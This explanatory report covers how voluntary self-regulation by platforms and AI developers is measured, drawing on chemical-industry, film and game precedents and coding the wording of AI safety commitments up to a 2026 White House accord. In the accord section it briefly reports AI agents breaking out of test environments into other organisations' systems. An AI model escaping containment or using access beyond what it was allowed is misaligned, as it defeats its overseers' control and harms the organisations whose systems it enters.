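# Measuring and comparing voluntary self-regulation by social media platforms and AI developers

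## What counts as voluntary self-regulation and how it is measured

Voluntary self-regulation means rules and safeguards that a company or an industry adopts and oversees itself, without a legal duty to do so. Film studios, toy makers and chemical companies practised it long before the internet, and social media platforms and AI developers have relied on it for most of their history. Social media platforms are services whose main content comes from their users, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. The companies that run them write their own rules on abuse or false claims and employ people to enforce them. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models. Much of what they do to check whether a model is dangerous before releasing it began voluntarily.

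Several companies belong to both sectors. Google owns YouTube and trains the Gemini models. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and both train their own models. Elon Musk's companies run X and train the Grok models. These firms are useful for comparing the sectors because the owner is the same while the product differs.

Whether either sector has done much, and which has done more, depends first on what one counts.

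### One company or a whole industry

In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie report that some scholars apply the term "self-regulation" to any rule from a non-governmental body, while others apply it only to rules that the regulated company itself writes and enforces. The three researchers adopt the definition in Coglianese and Mendelson's *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (2010): a system in which the target of regulation, a firm or sometimes its industry association, "imposes commands and consequences upon itself". Commitments, meaning specific public promises by a company about its own conduct, often fall short of this definition because breaking them carries no penalty. Studies of technology companies still count these promises, so researchers have to check separately whether anything happens when a company breaks one.

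A company that regulates itself alone can make its rules as strict as it likes, but it bears the full cost. Cusumano and colleagues cite Ian Maitland's 1985 argument that managers who would gladly accept a restriction hold back because they cannot be sure their rivals will interpret their own obligations as strictly. An industry body can ease that fear by binding all its members at once. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of consumer protection, reserves the term for groups of firms. It also lists common problems with these groups: members may weaken the rules until everyone will sign, and firms that stay outside still benefit if the scheme prevents legislation.

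When a company regulates itself alone, it is enough to examine that company. Measuring a joint code also requires knowing how much of the market the signatories (the companies that signed) cover and how each of them behaves, because signing a code is not evidence of a company's conduct.

### From purely voluntary to binding law

Maria Luisa Stasi and Pier Luigi Parcu distinguished three models of regulation in 2021. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, a study of the European Union's code on disinformation, reproduce them in roughly this form:

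| Model | Who makes the rules | Influence of the state | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory | Companies, which comply voluntarily while the state mainly observes | Weak | Power moves from the public to the private sector; little accountability; no protection of fundamental rights |
| Co-regulatory | The regulator and the companies, by negotiation | Medium | Regulatory capture |
| Statutory | Lawmakers or regulators, with state enforcement | Strong | Unlikely to keep up with technology; could serve to justify censorship |

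Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. Stasi and Parcu treat the three models as parts of one spectrum, and much self-regulation in practice falls between the first two rows, where companies act freely but know a law may follow.

In 2010, for example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill. The wireless industry's association then revised its own consumer code, and the FCC put the rule on hold while reserving the right to act if companies did not comply. No law required the new code, but it would be odd to call it spontaneous. Cusumano and colleagues count such conduct as self-regulation even when an implicit threat prompted it, which seems right as a definition, provided that one records the threat. Such conduct is also common.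 Harrison reports in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that when the European Commission asked firms about voluntary environmental agreements in the 1990s, about two thirds named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit.

Self-regulation becomes co-regulation when a public authority takes a formal role. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which covers television and video-sharing platforms, self-regulating firms develop, monitor and enforce their own guidelines. Co-regulation adds a legal link through which the authority recognises the scheme, audits its processes or helps to fund it, and the state can step in if the scheme misses its objectives. *Who Is Responsible for Disinformation?* (De Blasio and Selva, 2021) sorts the policies of 11 European countries into four models: pure self-regulation, "regulated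 self-regulation", accountability that state and platforms decide together, and accountability set by law. The OECD borrows a classification with five degrees of state involvement. The lightest is "tacit", where the state gives little open support but can still have implicit influence.

A code can move from self-regulation towards co-regulation. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from September 2018 (Quintel and Ullrich, 2018, *Self Regulation of Fundamental Rights*). It started as self-regulation, although the European Commission had initiated it. It has since become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that since 2023 has required large platforms to assess risks, report on moderation and undergo yearly audits. Signing is still optional, but *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, describes consequences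 for very large platforms either way. If a platform signs, independent auditors check its commitments every year. If it refuses, it must explain how else it meets its duties under the Act, and it risks infringement proceedings and fines. In practice this is co-regulation, so compliance figures from before and after the change measure different things.

Some oversight of AI developers is voluntary but is not self-regulation. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order under which developers may give the government early access to advanced models for security review. Developers can decline, but the government does the reviewing, so they are not overseeing themselves. In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), BBB National Programs distinguishes such review from independent industry self-regulation, which in its view needs standards, transparency and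 some outside means of judging conduct against them. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American industries and so has an interest in the distinction, but the distinction holds. The government also used compulsory powers within days of the order, taking export-control action over Anthropic's latest models on June 12.

### The main forms

Codes and accords are joint documents in which several companies make the same promises. An audit is an outsider's check against a stated standard, and it counts as voluntary when the company invites the auditor without having to. "Trust and safety" is the platforms' name for the staff and systems they use to write and enforce rules on content and conduct. Platforms also publish regular transparency reports, with figures and explanations about how they apply their own rules or handle government requests.

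Among AI developers, the nearest equivalent to a platform's rulebook is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some companies also set up outside boards with a say over particular decisions. The best known is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions to remove or keep posts.

### Five places to measure

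All of these forms can be measured at any point in a chain that runs from a promise to the resources a company commits, the activity those resources fund, the output, and finally the outcome, which is the intended change in harm or safety. Evaluators mostly measure the early stages, where data are available. Harrison, writing about pollution, separates "outputs" such as inspections from "outcomes" such as emissions and from "impacts" on health or the environment, and finds that evaluators of voluntary programmes often settle for even softer goals, such as better relations between business and government. They frequently have little choice. Of 137 voluntary agreements that the European Commission examined in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring, and 47 did not require any monitoring.

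The easiest things to measure are how many promises a company has made, how specific they are, and what share it has kept. But the number of promises depends on what counts as one. The 2022 version of the EU disinformation code contains 44 commitments, divided into 128 "measures", which are divided further into items that a signatory must report. One commitment, on researchers' access to data, contains four measures, so a company that honours it has kept either one promise or four. Mündges and Park chose measures as their unit because they judged commitments too broad and reporting items too fine. A more serious problem is that a company can raise the share of promises it keeps by promising less.

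Resources are the staff, money and, for AI developers, computing power that go to safety work. These figures show that a company has put resources into its promises, but not whether it used them well. They also depend on which engineers the company chooses to count as safety staff. Headcount has to be judged against the size of the service, since a thousand moderators may be plenty for a service in one language and far too few for a service in eighty. When a company replaces reviewers with software, its headcount falls whether the reviewing gets better or worse.

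Activity measures count what staff did, such as posts reviewed, tests run on a model, or audits completed. These procedures may have no effect. Harrison describes a Canadian chemical industry code whose auditors checked that a plant had every element of the required management system but did not check what the plant emitted. Similarly, an AI developer could run a hundred tests on a model and release it regardless of the results.

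Output is what the activity directly produces, such as posts removed, accounts closed, flaws fixed or a release delayed. It is closer to what the public cares about, but it is often unclear whether more output is a good sign. If a platform removes twice as much hate speech as last year, its moderators may have become better at finding it, or its users may be posting twice as much.

Outcomes are the harm that remains, such as how often users still see abusive posts or how often someone uses a model to commit fraud. They matter most but have the poorest data. The company usually holds the figures, and its self-reports, which nobody else has checked, may be slanted. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) therefore studied an American programme to cut toxic emissions using data that plants must file by law rather than voluntary disclosures, because earlier research had found strategic bias in what firms volunteered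 about their greenhouse gas reductions. Outcomes are also hard to measure for AI developers because safety frameworks are partly meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, and the absence of a catastrophe does not distinguish a careful company from a lucky one.

### Validity, reliability and what would have happened anyway

A measure is valid if it tracks the thing it stands for. Researchers cannot observe "safety culture" or "responsibility" directly, so they use proxies. *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs* (Borck, Coglianese and Nash, 2008) sorts these into two kinds. Revealed proxies record behaviour, such as the number of lawsuits that campaigners bring against polluters. Expressed proxies record opinions, such as survey answers about trust. Lawsuits may fall because relations have improved or because the campaigners have run out of money, and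 survey answers shift with the wording of the question. Sometimes researchers cannot tell whether an increase is good or bad, since more complaints from a plant's neighbours might mean that the relationship has worsened or that the two sides have started talking. The paper recommends collecting several proxies for the same thing, which helps as long as they do not all share one flaw.

A measure is reliable if a second person applying it gets the same result. For their study of the EU code, Mündges and Park graded 859 pages of reports from five companies. Two coders independently scored each company's answer on each measure in the code from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the lead authors then settled every disagreement. This procedure limits the influence of any one coder's judgment. But the resulting grades are a dependable measure only of how fully a company reported, so a platform could earn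 a 3 for a complete and candid account of a warning label that has no effect.

The hardest problem is estimating the counterfactual, meaning what the company would have done without the promise. Harrison describes three baselines, each more demanding than the last. The first is the company's conduct in an earlier year. The second is "business as usual", an estimate of how the company would have behaved over the same period without the programme. The third is an estimate of what a different policy, such as a law, would have achieved.

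The fair baseline depends on why the company acted. Harrison names three possible motives: to save money, to please customers and investors, or to keep regulation away. A platform removes spam because spam drives off users and advertisers. It would do so without a code, so listing spam removal among a code's successes credits the code with ordinary business. If the company acted to forestall a law, the proper comparison is with that law. Outsiders seldom know the motive, and a firm can have all three at once. Companies that volunteer also differ from the rest, since the first to sign tend to be those that have to change least.

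A standard remedy is the method that statisticians call differences-in-differences. Borck and colleagues explain that it takes four sets of data: participants before and after they joined, and non-participants at the same two times. The estimated effect is

(participants after − participants before) − (non-participants after − non-participants before).

The method assumes that participants would have changed in the same way as non-participants if they had not taken part. It is difficult to apply to technology companies because nearly all the largest platforms signed the EU code, leaving few non-participants to compare them with. Twitter became a non-participant when it left the code in May 2023, but Elon Musk had also bought the company, so any change in its conduct could be due to the new owner as easily as to the exit.

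### An invented example

Suppose that two platforms, Alder and Birch, each publish a list of safety promises. A year later a researcher obtains these figures:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 20 | 10 |
| Promises kept | 18 (90%) | 6 (60%) |
| Harmful posts seen per 1,000 users a month, before the promises | 50 | 13 |
| Harmful posts seen per 1,000 users a month, a year later | 30 | 12 |

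Alder is clearly ahead of Birch on promises, having made twice as many and kept a larger share. But the average Alder user sees two and a half times as much harmful material as the average Birch user, so Birch is clearly ahead on exposure per user. Adding up harm across all users can put Alder ahead again. If Alder has 50 million users and Birch has 200 million, people see 1.5 million harmful posts a month on Alder and 2.4 million on Birch.

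None of this shows whether the promises had any effect. Birch's figure may be low because it is a network for accountants, where hardly anyone posts abuse. Alder's figure fell by 20, but a third platform, Cedar, promised nothing and its figure fell from 50 to 35 over the same year, perhaps because a cheaper filter came on the market. If Alder's figure would have fallen as much as Cedar's without the promises, they account for a drop of only 5. Cedar is the wrong comparison for Birch, whose figure fell by 1. The same calculation would imply that Birch's promises raised harm by 14, but Birch started at 13 and could not have fallen by 15.

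A person choosing which service to let a child use should look at remaining harm per user. A legislator deciding whether promises can replace a law needs the figure of 5, the only figure here that can't be found in a company's own report.

### Main voluntary instruments, 2008–2026

- October 2008: Global Network Initiative
- 2010: Google's first transparency report
- May 2016: EU Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online
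- September 2016: Partnership on AI
- June 2017: Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism
- September 2018: EU Code of Practice on Disinformation
- May 2019: Christchurch Call
- October 2020: Oversight Board begins taking cases
- February 2021: Digital Trust & Safety Partnership
- June 2022: Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation
- July 2023: White House voluntary AI commitments; Frontier Model Forum
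- September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy
- October 2023: G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers
- December 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework
- February 2024: Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul); Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework
- July 2025: EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
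- June 2026: US executive order on voluntary review of advanced AI models

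## Whether self-regulation changed conduct in older industries

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, made a comparison like the one between Alder and Cedar using real chemical companies. They followed about 1,500 American firms over ten years and compared how much toxic material was released by the plants of the minority that had adopted a voluntary code and by the plants of the rest. Researchers have hardly begun to apply this design to technology companies.

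### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In US polls, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one firm's carelessness hurt the others. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

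Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. It required firms to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

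King and Lenox used legally required reports instead of these self-assessments. Since 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required American plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, whether or not their owners have signed a voluntary code. King and Lenox converted the reports of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 into a score in three steps.

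1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. The EPA sets a quantity above which a firm must report an accidental spill: one pound for arsenic, 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Dividing each release by that quantity makes a pound of arsenic count as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
2. For every branch of the industry and every year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with a given number of employees. A plant's score is the gap between its actual and expected emissions, on a standardised scale. A positive score means that the plant is dirtier than others of its size and kind.
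3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than comparable non-members, by 0.045 points a year. The gap is small compared with the standard deviation of scores across firms, which was 0.80, but it is the opposite of what the code was meant to achieve. When King and Lenox ran a stricter analysis that compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relies only on firms that changed their status, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the code made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

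The data also included three years from before the code, which allowed a differences-in-differences comparison. The table shows how much the yearly rate at which firms and plants cut their total weighted emissions changed from 1987–89 to 1990–96, in percentage points.

| | Firms | Individual plants |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members | +10.8 | +13.1 |
| Members | +1.7 | +5.7 |
| Difference | −9.1 | −7.4 |

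The differences stayed significant, at −10.8 and −8.6, when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant with itself. Over the same decade, the whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but the firms that had sped up their reductions were those outside the Responsible Care code. The industry total alone could therefore have led someone to wrongly judge the code a great success.

There are reasons to treat this result with caution, though none of them makes it evidence that the code worked. The models explain less than 7% of the variation in improvement, partly because pollution falls in sudden steps when a plant installs new equipment. Members may have looked dirtier at the start only because they reported their emissions more honestly. King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the firms that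 had not signed. If so, non-members' improvement was partly due to the code, and comparing members with them makes the code look less effective than it was. The study also covers only toxic emissions, while Responsible Care dealt with worker safety and emergencies as well.

### Why the dirtier firms joined

In 1990, chemical firms in the voluntary scheme Responsible Care were more likely than non-members to pollute more than expected for their size and product, and more likely to work in the industry's more polluting sectors. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which gave them more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. By contrast, the first firms to sign a voluntary scheme are often those with the least to change.

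King and Lenox offer two explanations for why the dirtier firms joined. The innocent one is that a firm that has not yet made the easy improvements has the most to learn from meeting its competitors. The other is that membership protects firms from blame. After an accident, a member can say that it was following accepted practice, and because every member has adopted the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell the good firms from the bad. Economists call it adverse selection when the firms with the most to hide are the keenest to join, and moral hazard when members make less effort after joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, since the whole industry is often harmed when a single firm fails to regulate itself.

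A certificate alone does not ensure that a firm follows the standard. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied firms in China certified to International Organization for Standardization standards and found that they chose how far to comply, depending partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

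The direction of the bias is unknown for social media platforms and AI developers. A platform in the middle of a scandal has the same reason to sign a code as a heavily polluting chemical firm, while a developer that already employs a large safety team can sign with almost no extra work or expense. Separating the code's effect from these motives requires data from before the companies signed.

### Inspection and the keeping of promises

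Some firms do keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which ones do, using American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to self-regulation were more likely to follow through when government inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

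So inspection helped, but explicit threats did not. Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation depends on an organisation's own belief that it ought to comply, which a company that promises under duress may hold only weakly. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement. However, the plants they studied already had legal limits to meet and inspectors to check them. Many of AI developers' promises go beyond any statute, so there may be no inspector whose visits could have the same effect.

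The American nuclear industry is an example of such backing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set and check safety standards. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to oversee than the chemical association, and regulation had already dampened competition among them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees's verdict comes from a case study with no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the chemical figures. Still, it led King and Lenox to suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

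The chemical industry later moved some way towards this. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care responded to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, mandatory security programme included third-party verification. In the same article, Lenox credited the industry's overall clean-up mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. King has since been more hopeful, writing in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the research helped Responsible Care to improve. He has an obvious interest in that claim, though he cites a federal government report for it. He also lists what effective programmes have in common, starting with outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and then including impartial checks.

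### Films, games and cigarettes

Age ratings are easier to test than emissions, because anyone can see whether a shop sells an adult game to a child. Over several years, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent unaccompanied teenagers to try to buy cinema tickets, recordings and games that carried age warnings, and measured the share who succeeded. The test requires no data from the companies, the sales clerk does not know it is under way, and it works the same way in all three industries. Cusumano and colleagues report that in 2009 the FTC told Congress that the game industry had the strongest self-regulatory code of the three. The game industry's rating board also audits retailers and can fine companies up to $1 million for submitting incomplete or misleading material.

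A rating system depends on how films are rated as well as on whether cinemas enforce the ratings. Cinemas could turn away every unaccompanied 13-year-old from films rated R (restricted) while the raters allowed more violence in PG-13 films, which anyone may see. Cusumano and colleagues cite one study that found more gun violence in PG-13 films than in R-rated ones, and another that found the American film industry's raters were more lenient than government regulators abroad towards violent films with high appeal to teenagers. PG-13 films earned 48% of American box office revenue between 1995 and 2020, so the industry has a financial incentive to rate films leniently.

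The film and video game rating systems both grew out of attempts to avoid government regulation. Hollywood's trade association drew up a list of "don'ts" in the 1920s, which producers largely ignored. The association wrote a stricter code in 1930 but enforced it loosely until Catholic campaigners threatened a boycott and it began to levy fines of $25,000. New York's official censors then recorded a 70% fall between 1934 and 1940 in films that needed cuts or bans. The video game industry created its rating board after a senator warned at a 1993 hearing that Congress would police the industry if it could not police itself.

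Cigarette makers resisted for longer. In the 1960s their trade institute advised members not to sponsor programmes for young audiences. The major firms accepted the advice, but the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. The companies offered to stop broadcast advertising only when federal agencies were already preparing warnings and a ban, and Congress banned the advertisements anyway.

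Cusumano and colleagues draw on these histories, as well as airline booking systems and several internet companies, to argue that self-regulation works best when firms see a credible threat of regulation and can bear the cost of restraint. Without a threat, they have little reason to act. If restraint would cost too much, they prefer to fight the regulator through lobbying and the courts. Film ratings cost the studios little, but tobacco companies relied heavily on advertising to sell cigarettes.

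The argument is plausible, but this evidence cannot establish it. Cusumano and colleagues call their sample "small and exploratory" and say that they did not choose it at random. They picked older industries with few, similar firms, conditions that earlier research had identified as favourable to self-regulation. All of those industries also faced a threat of further government intervention, so the sample cannot show what firms do without one, just as a study of Responsible Care members alone could not have shown what the code achieved.

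The auction site eBay comes closest to an exception. In the late 1990s federal lawmakers mostly opposed regulating online commerce, yet eBay tightened its rules against fraud in 1999, and complaints fell from 30 to 25 per million listings. But the FTC was bringing cases against fraudulent sellers, and eBay had its reputation to protect.

Short and Toffel's finding complicates the argument further, because the plants they studied kept their promises better when nobody had explicitly threatened them. The two accounts can be reconciled if threats are the main reason companies adopt codes and inspections are the main reason they later comply. If so, the number of new codes after each round of political pressure would be a good measure of the threat but a poor measure of how companies behaved.

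### The case for rating social media

In *Can social media companies engage in self-regulation?*, Turner Lee (2024) wants social media companies to copy the film, music and game industries. She proposes an independent body in which companies, government and civil society would agree on what content is acceptable for children and teenagers and develop matching labels or ratings. She also expects legislation and does not offer the body as a substitute for it. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation, part of BBB National Programs, paid for the paper, though the views are Turner Lee's own.

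She acknowledges that one set of standards may not fit all platforms. Film studios all make films, but LinkedIn exists for professional contacts and Discord ties social networking to gaming. She suggests that professional networks, video platforms and services for short texts might need separate bodies. She also replies that the older industries had similar arguments and eventually agreed. However, she notes that when American radio broadcasters tried to regulate themselves in 1926, the attempt collapsed, and Congress passed a law the next year.

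Raters in the older systems also had the advantage of judging a finished product, which may matter more than the variety of companies. Game publishers originally sent a 30-minute tape of a game's most graphic scenes for a small panel to watch. A social media feed keeps changing, and two 13-year-olds with the same app can see very different things. A ratings body could still assess what stays fixed for a while, such as age checks, default settings and whether strangers can message a child. But parents might well mistake a rating of these safeguards for a rating of what their children will see.

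### What carries over to platforms and AI developers

The comparison group is the hardest part to copy. Platforms sometimes sign the same code at different times, which makes some comparisons possible. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube joined the EU's code on hate speech in May 2016, Instagram, Snapchat and Dailymotion in 2018, and TikTok in September 2020. A researcher could test whether TikTok's conduct changed after it signed, relative to platforms whose status stayed the same. That would require measurements of TikTok made the same way before and after September 2020. The comparison would also include only eight companies, whereas King and Lenox had about 1,500 and still found their results sensitive to the choice of model. There are similarly few leading AI developers, and they often sign the same documents, so even a large effect could be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences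 between firms.

Researchers can find more cases inside one company. If a commitment applies only in Europe, the same platform's users elsewhere can serve as the comparison group. But if the company changes its software worldwide, both groups improve and the commitment appears to have had no effect. King and Lenox faced the same problem with their non-members.

Data from before the scheme are easier to get for some AI models than for factories. Nobody can now measure what a chimney emitted in 1986, and posts that a platform deleted years ago are mostly unavailable. But where a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), outsiders can run today's test on models released before and after a commitment. They would have to adjust for capability, much as King and Lenox adjusted for a plant's size and product, because a newer model can do more harm simply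 by being more capable. For models that run only on the developer's own computers, this comparison is possible only if the developer keeps old versions available.

The independent record of outcomes depended on a law. King and Lenox studied one of America's most closely measured industries, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. The FTC's method requires much less, and researchers have since used a similar one on platforms by posing as ordinary users. This method can detect failures that a single attempt reveals, such as an app that admits a 12-year-old or a chatbot that gives instructions its developer has promised to block, but it cannot measure the total harm a service does.

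Catastrophes are also too rare to measure this way. Even chemical accidents were too rare for King and Lenox to use. For the disasters that AI developers want to prevent, researchers have to rely instead on tests of the model and its safeguards, and argue separately that the test results reflect the real danger.

Platforms and AI developers also lack anything like the EPA's table of spill quantities. No agency has set relative weights for online harms such as insults, death threats, fraud and leaked passwords. The chemical weights were also open to dispute. Their correlation with a newer set that the EPA was developing was only 0.43, and they agreed even less with a measure from Purdue University. King and Lenox repeated their analysis with the Purdue measure and reached the same findings. Anyone who combines different online harms into one score could likewise publish the result under several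 sets of weights.

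## What companies promised and what they withdrew

King and Lenox did not need to analyze the wording of Responsible Care because they had emissions data. Researchers have no comparable record for platforms and AI developers, so they often start by studying the companies' promises. The wording of a promise cannot show whether a company kept it, but it does show how easily others could detect a breach. Researchers measure this by coding, which means answering the same questions about every text. The four most important questions are whether the duty is firm or hedged, whether it includes a number or a date, whether anyone outside the company checks compliance, and whether there is a penalty for breaking the promise.

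### Coding a promise

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. They pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents).

This promise, one of the boldest that AI developers have made, passes one of the four tests. The duty is firm, since the companies "commit" to it. But it sets no number, because each company defines its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It doesn't require outside checks either, since companies need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess whether they are following their own policies. It also carries no penalty.

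Companies can hedge a promise through its verb or through a condition attached to it. In its subscription form for the EU's disinformation code, TikTok wrote that it "will endeavour" to meet the timetable but might not always manage it (TikTok, 2025). The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the Seoul text. A company that means to keep its promises has good reason to word them carefully, so a hedge is not always a sign of bad faith.

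Simply counting promises can miss small changes in their wording. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises that AI companies made in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), from a second round that September, has the same eight headings but more conditions. In July, companies promised to give "significant attention" to a list of dangers when red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. In September, they promised to do so "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". They also agreed to share information only in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", which companies help to set when they negotiate contracts.

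The scope also widened, which partly offsets these hedges. The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

Four yes-or-no questions don't capture such differences, and some researchers use more detailed schemes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. However, the results of such a detailed assessment depend partly on how the criteria are weighted.

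### Four texts compared

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is by far the longest of the four. Brookings notes that the 2022 revision more than doubled the 21 commitments of the 2018 original. The revised code's 128 measures cover advertising that funds disinformation, political advertising, fake accounts and other manipulation, tools for users, access for researchers, work with fact-checkers, and the running of the code itself. Some are concrete, such as publishing the main parameters of the software that recommends posts. According to its Transparency Centre, the code had 34 signatories at its launch on 16 June 2022, including advertisers, fact-checkers and campaign groups as well as platforms.

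The European Commission lets each signatory choose which of the code's commitments to accept, so companies that signed the code may have committed to very different things.

The White House commitments of 2023 are much shorter. Companies promised to test their models internally and with outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Companies would want to do several of these things anyway. The text describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products" and unreleased models as "core intellectual property".

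In Seoul, companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The fourth text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, is a single page plus signatures.

| | Firm or hedged? | Number or date? | Outside check? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU disinformation code, 2022 | Each signatory chooses its measures | Six months to carry them out, seven to report; performance indicators | Public reports and a joint task-force; yearly independent audits since the code joined the DSA | None in the original scheme; possible fines under the DSA |
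| White House commitments, 2023 | Mixed: "commit to" but also "work toward" | None; in effect until regulation replaces them | Outside experts help test models, but nobody checks compliance | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Mostly firm verbs, with many conditions | One date, for publishing a framework | Optional | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Firm verbs, vague standards such as "robust" | None in the text; dates added in December | An external auditor that the company chooses | None |

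The penalty column is easy to misread for the EU code. Silicon UK's *EU’s ‘Revised’ Disinformation Code Of Practice Backed By Tech Giants* reported that platforms breaking the code risked fines of up to 6% of global turnover. Any such fine would fall under the DSA, which did not yet apply to platforms when they signed the code.

A date makes a promise far easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published safety frameworks in March 2025 and noted that 20 companies had by then signed in Seoul. No similar count is possible for a promise to "prioritize research".

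### The White House accord of 2026

The accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which executives agreed to it. He was thus its chief author, with some help from officials. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI.

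The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
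3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives the reports.

Six executives signed alongside President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several attendees who did not sign: Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in Seoul, so the newer document covers fewer of the large developers.

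The original text had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced dates that it had agreed with the six companies:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and hold a meeting of the board committee.

The last item is less firm than the others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. As of 6 December, both deadlines were still ahead. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could fully meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

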